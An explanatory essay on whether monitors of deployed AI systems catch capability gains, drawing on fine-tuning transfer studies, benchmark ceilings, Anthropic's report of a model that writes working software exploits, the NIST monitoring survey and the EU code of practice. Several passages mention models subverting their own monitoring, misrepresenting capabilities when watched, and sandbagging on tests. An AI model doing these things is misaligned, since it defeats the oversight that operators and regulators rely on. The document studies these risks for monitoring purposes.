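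Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers work on all the abilities at once. In the deep world, monitoring a few tasks would reveal gains on others. In the contingent world, it would reveal them only if whatever improved the system also improved performance on the monitored tasks. For example, an agent's notes on one company's software are unlikely to improve its performance on a monitored billing task.

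Ruan and colleagues leave extending their approach to fine-tuning (further training on selected data) to future work. Fine-tuning experiments change one model at a time, and they show that a narrow gain can come with losses elsewhere. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares a small model fine-tuned for research on ageing with the model it came from. On questions formatted like its training data, accuracy rose from 22% to 63%. It fell from 38% to 22% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and from 70% to 7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. An operator who monitored only the two general tests would have received an alarm but taken it for decay. Some of the fall may reflect a change in how the model answers, as with GPT-4's code in 2023.

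The training method matters as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked solutions from a larger model, and in reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for each correct answer it produced. Each row of the table gives average scores on four benchmarks.

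| Type of task | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

A monitor tracking the average in the last row would have shown a decline for one version and a gain for the other, although both had become much better at mathematics. The averages also hide differences between benchmarks in the same row. Reinforcement learning raised the instruction-following score only from 69.2 to 70.0, so a monitor on that benchmark alone would probably have missed the gain in mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, the score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 68.6, while that on a coding benchmark fell from 29.7 to 21.9.

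Reinforcement learning on one kind of task often improves performance on others, but unevenly. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on chat prompts improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one subject at a time and tested it on the others. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by 5.0 points. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics helped with other mathematics problems but not readily with code or science, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle.

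Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on code raised a mathematics score by 9.4 points, while fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a code score by about one point. On those figures, a monitor that tracks mathematics scores would pick up a model that had been learning to code, but one that tracks only code scores would miss gains from learning mathematics.

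Even on similar tests, scores can move in opposite directions. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) varied the mixture of data used to train small models from scratch. Scores on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, tended to fall slightly when scores on the other common-sense tests rose.

All of these experiments changed the model's weights, but the support agent's notes don't. The notes therefore shouldn't damage its general skills much, but they probably won't improve them much either, and the memory experiments described earlier found only mixed transfer between kinds of task. The score on technical questions is the most likely to reveal a gain in the security skill, because those questions draw on the same notes. None of the studies above tested whether two such measures change together. To do that, a researcher would have to save a copy of an agent every month, score each copy on both kinds of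 task, and check whether the monthly changes correlate.

### Monitored tasks near their ceiling

Suppose the technical score does track the security skill. The monitor can still fail if the score has no room to rise. If the agent gets 98% of 100 test cases right, the largest possible gain is two points, while the standard error is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100) = 0.014

or 1.4 points. A perfect score would not settle the matter. An agent that had not improved at all would get all 100 right with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even if the operator knew the original rate exactly, a perfect score would need 149 cases to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 98% to 99%, the operator would need about 1,000.

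Another problem is that the reversed error-rate test can never raise an alarm here. With an error rate of 2% at launch and a tolerance of five points, the error rate would have to fall below minus 3%.

Task difficulty matters because σ is S-shaped. Suppose the agent's general ability rises enough to add 1 to the input to σ on every task.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain in points | Standard error with 100 cases |
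|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 | 2.2 |

The same improvement is obvious on the medium task but indistinguishable from noise on the easy one. Operators tend to deploy an agent on tasks it already does well, so their routine scores will often come from easy tasks.

Public benchmarks have this problem too. Zhu cites a 2026 study of sixty benchmarks in which nearly half were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models. One remedy is to combine tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI merges 41 benchmarks into a single index so that models remain comparable after individual tests saturate. An operator could likewise add harder technical cases to a stored test as the agent improves.

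Saturation also weakens the evidence for common factors, because scores that are all close to 100% vary little. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The drop could mean that models were becoming more specialised, but the later group had only four models, and at least one benchmark was close to its ceiling.

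### An ability its developer had not trained for

Anthropic reported a sharp gain of this kind in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. They say they did not explicitly train the model to do this, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

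Mythos Preview was much better than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting software flaws. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none.

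Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023, described performance as already improving rapidly before Mythos Preview. A month before Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. But Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits on its own was still close to zero, so that score gave almost no warning.

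Other scores rose in the same release. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026), a blog post from a security company, reports that the new model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, the score rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. A two-sided monitor on either score would very probably have raised an alarm, as the objection predicts. But an operator could not have inferred from a 13-point rise in software repair that exploit development had gone from almost never working to working routinely.

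Benchmark ceilings also hid part of the difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Early comparisons had suggested that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview, partly because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated and partly because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap between the two models in exploit development.

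The evidence is less clear for finding flaws, which is the support agent's skill. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so some of the rise may come from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked.

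The case supports the objection for new models, where general training improves many skills at once. It provides little evidence about an agent whose notes concern one company's software. Even for Mythos Preview, Anthropic learned how large the gain was by testing exploit development directly. When most existing benchmarks became too easy for the model, the team gave it real programs and asked it to find unknown flaws.

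### Searching for abilities

Anthropic's testers knew which ability to look for. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, propose a method for when nobody does. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another model, the "subject", which can be a copy of itself. The method works in a loop:

1. Keep an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
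2. Show the scientist a random sample of the archive and ask for an interesting new type of task. The scientist writes it as a program, with instructions and a way of scoring answers, then checks it for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
3. Compare the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, using embeddings to find them, and discard it if it isn't new enough.
4. Have the subject try the task several times. Record a capability if it consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

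With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, code, law and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence, one after another. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgement (an F1 score of 0.86).

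The method has limits as a way to find new skills. The automatic judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, where a surprising new ability is most likely to appear. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of proposals still counted as new, so the search probably left many abilities unexplored. The experiments used models from 2024, and today's stronger models would probably be better at writing and judging tasks.

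Lu and colleagues reran all 1,330 tasks, unchanged, on a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. They did not use the method to follow one system over time, but an operator could do so by rerunning an archive on the support agent each month and looking for tasks that it used to fail and now solves. With 1,330 separate tests at the 5% level, an agent that hadn't changed would still produce about 67 false alarms, so the operator would need a stricter threshold or a second round of attempts to confirm each gain.

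The search must also propose the right task. If each proposal had an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing the new skill, a search of 5,000 rounds would miss it 37% of the time. A scientist told only that the subject was a customer-service agent might never suggest attacking the company's software. Giving it the agent's notes and asking what they might make possible should improve the odds, though nobody seems to have tested this. The operator would also have to supply an isolated copy of the software and a reliable way to check whether each attack worked. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that automatically detects memory errors, but many flaws in a login page or payment form would need a different check.

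## What the 2026 US government report on AI monitoring asks monitors to find

Official documents can influence whether operators treat looking for new abilities as part of monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) in March 2026. In it, Rao and colleagues surveyed the problems people face when they monitor AI systems in use. The report's wording and headings mostly concern systems that stop working as they should, but worries about new capabilities appear in several places.

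### How the survey came about

The team at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly with suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 people, including academics, outside evaluators and people from companies that deploy AI. These figures add up to 216, but the methods appendix gives a total of over 250. The literature review grew to 87 papers and stopped at June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the papers and workshop notes by category and type of problem.

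The report is a survey of challenges in monitoring AI systems. It sets no requirements and recommends no detector, and it lists the lack of agreed monitoring standards as one of the challenges. Rao and colleagues didn't measure how often any problem occurs, so their findings show what practitioners and researchers were worried about in the first half of 2025, not how deployed systems most often fail.

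They divide monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question.

| Category | Guiding question | One of the challenges listed |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting performance degradation and drift |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Limited understanding of how users behave |
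| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Tracing the effects of openly released models |

None of the six questions asks what else a system has become able to do.

### Degradation in the headings, capability in the text

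Whether the support agent would "continue to work as intended" depends on how its operator reads that phrase. If the agent resolves customers' problems as well as it did at launch, the natural answer is yes, regardless of what it has learned about security flaws from its notes. An operator could read "as intended" more strictly and decide that the agent should not be able to attack the company's software, but would then have to write that limit down and test it.

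The challenges that the report lists under functionality mostly suggest that monitors should look for declining performance. The challenge on degradation and drift includes a workshop participant's question about how to detect when a model becomes "stale", and the codebook at the end of the report uses the same question to illustrate the whole category. Another challenge is the effort of tracking a system for long enough to notice degradation or changes in users' preferences.

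The formal definition of functionality monitoring is broader. It covers "measuring system functions, capabilities, and features", and continuing to work as intended is only an example of its purpose. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the survey, omits the words "for example", which makes working as intended the only purpose. The page also lists degradation and drift among its highlighted barriers, but not new capabilities.

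Two of the functionality challenges could also apply to capability gains. Participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and a deviation can be a rise or a fall. They also lacked good ways to compare models, which an operator would need to tell whether a new version can do more than the old one.

Rao and colleagues observe that people who discussed functionality were more concerned with how to monitor than with what to monitor, which could vary by use case. Choosing what to monitor by use case makes sense for a fraud filter, whose job determines what to score, but for the support agent it produces a list of customer-service tasks that leaves out security. Some participants recognised this kind of risk when they discussed incentives, mentioning the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easiest to get.

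Concerns about capability appear in three other parts of the report:

- **Information sharing (section 3.1.2).** Rao's team quotes a paper by Manheim and others, who want monitoring to be a public process that anticipates misuse "rather than reacting as new implicit capabilities are discovered".
- **Security (section 3.2.4).** Participants asked how to monitor emerging or unexpected capabilities with security implications. Their example was a model that tries to subvert its own monitoring, which is as much about what a model attempts as about what it can do.
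- **Timing (section 3.3.3).** An open question, taken from an essay by Berglund, is what should trigger a re-evaluation.

The security section also quotes Yampolskiy's warning that a system aware of being monitored could misrepresent its capabilities. The codebook includes a related question about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If the support agent did this on a security test, even a detector designed to find gains would find none in its scores.

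The report does not list new capabilities as a separate challenge. Its summary tables put the passage from Manheim and others under an "immature information sharing ecosystem", and the participants' question about unexpected capabilities under deceptive behaviour. An operator who used those tables as a checklist would look for degradation and drift, but might not think to look for new capabilities.

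### The case for putting degradation first

For most deployed models this emphasis is reasonable. A credit scorecard, a fraud filter or a model that reads X-rays typically has fixed weights, no memory and no tools, so it can't learn a new skill after release. But the world changes, which causes errors that affect borrowers, customers and patients, and these may continue for months if nobody notices. An unnoticed rise in accuracy usually means only that the model is better than its operator thinks.

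Workshop participants complained that comprehensive monitoring is expensive and that qualified people are hard to hire. A hospital that can afford to check only 500 scans a month should probably use those checks to look for missed diagnoses, especially since needless alarms cause problems of their own.

The survey's purpose also favors a focus on decay. It is meant to support confident adoption of AI, and a hospital or bank deciding whether to adopt a system first wants to know that it will keep working. The survey gives no figures on how common or expensive decay is, so the case for this focus rests on how fixed models work and on what practitioners reported.

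The argument that a gain is harmless assumes a model confined to one job, so it is weaker for systems that change. Rao and colleagues write that their findings are particularly relevant to frontier generative AI, where providers release new versions quickly and operators add tools and memory. Participants described difficulty keeping up with vendors' new features, and according to a paper quoted in the report, agents change as well as their environments. These systems can still decay, as the models in Şenol's long dialogues did.

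### What prompts a new assessment under the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats growing capability as a reason to reassess a model. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The version published in July 2025 was still current in late 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers that version for signature and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) advises on how to interpret one of the code's commitments.

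According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the legal duties behind the code on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

The relevant chapter of the code, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about five to 15 such providers. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control.

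Before releasing a model, a provider assesses these risks and sends the AI Office a report explaining why they are acceptable. If the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, it must repeat the assessment and update the report. It has such grounds if, for example, the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially". Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its circumstances allow, such as access to tools. Other examples are changes in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and evidence that the earlier assessment was inaccurate.

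None of the prompts is a drift statistic. The code also calls for quicker, lighter tests at points that the provider chooses. It suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things, but not by drift. The closest suggestion is one of eleven methods for monitoring after release, which is to analyse logs and metadata of the model's inputs and outputs. A provider could calculate a population stability index from such logs and, because the lists are only examples, treat a high value as grounds for reassessment, but the code doesn't ask for either.

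| Event | Does the code give it as a reason to reassess? |
|---|---|
| The provider trains the model further | Yes, if capabilities change materially |
| The model gets new tools or more computing power per answer | Yes, if capabilities or affordances change materially |
| A customer's agent accumulates notes | Not by name, but it could count as a change in use |
| Everyday accuracy falls | Not by name, but unreliability counts as a propensity |
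| A drift detector raises an alarm | No |

The examples of how capabilities might change are all things somebody does to the model: further training, additional tools or more computing power. A provider that makes such a change knows about it without a detector. If the change is deliberate, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing it. A drift detector registers effects without identifying their cause. That would be most useful for unplanned gains, but the code depends on the provider finding out about those by other means.

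Regular deadlines provide some protection, because a provider must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. One exemption applies if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. A provider relying on that exemption needs evidence that these have not changed, and a flat drift statistic on users' requests would be poor evidence.

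### A comparison in which lower scores count as safe

The code also contains a one-sided test for gains. A provider can skip some of the work, including independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must meet this condition on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error:

score of new model ≤ score of reference model

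The benchmarks have to cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk in question. Only a higher score can disqualify the new model, whereas the Drift Detection Method (DDM) raises an alarm only when errors rise. A new model that does worse on every benchmark meets the condition. That makes sense for a test of dangerous capability but would be useless for checking quality.

The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 suggests that a more capable model may score lower because of how it formats its answers, and wrongly appear safer. The code makes this error less likely by requiring evaluators to draw out a model's best performance and guard against sandbagging. It also requires that no other known difference is likely to increase risk materially. For monitoring after release, providers must usually give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety restrictions, so that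 refusals are less likely to hide an ability.

Two models of very different ability could also count as equal if both score near the maximum on a benchmark. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should make this less likely.

The code also requires providers to plan for gains before they happen. When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for, among other things, "capability improvements after the time of assessment". Suppose a provider decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can solve half of a set of hard security tasks. The model solves 40% at release, but better tools and prompts typically add 15 percentage points over the following months. The provider should plan for 55% and introduce the safeguards at release. This margin leads the provider to act before the model's capabilities change, whereas the tolerance in the tests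 by Podkopaev and Ramdas delays an alarm.

Providers must also do open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and the limits of a model's capabilities. This is closer to a search for unmeasured skills than any drift detector is, but it is slow. The code's suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days, which is practical for a major release but not for an agent whose memory changes every day.

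### Who would notice the support agent's new skill

Suppose the software company bought the model behind its support agent from a provider that signed the code. The provider must assess the model and consider the kinds of software and tools that customers can be expected to combine it with. It might well test the model with a memory store, but it would not have this company's notes.

The company has the notes, but the chapter's commitments apply to the provider. If the company followed the NIST survey's question about functionality, it would check that the agent still handled customers' requests as intended, but it might never test the agent for security skills. Even if the provider learned of the gain, it might not consider it a systemic risk, because the code covers large-scale attacks, not flaws in one company's product.

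The provider could learn about such cases if its customers reported them. Rao and colleagues quote a study by Bommasani and others, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on information from its customers. Workshop participants asked what companies should report up and down this chain, and under what circumstances. The survey lists the exchange of such information as a gap.
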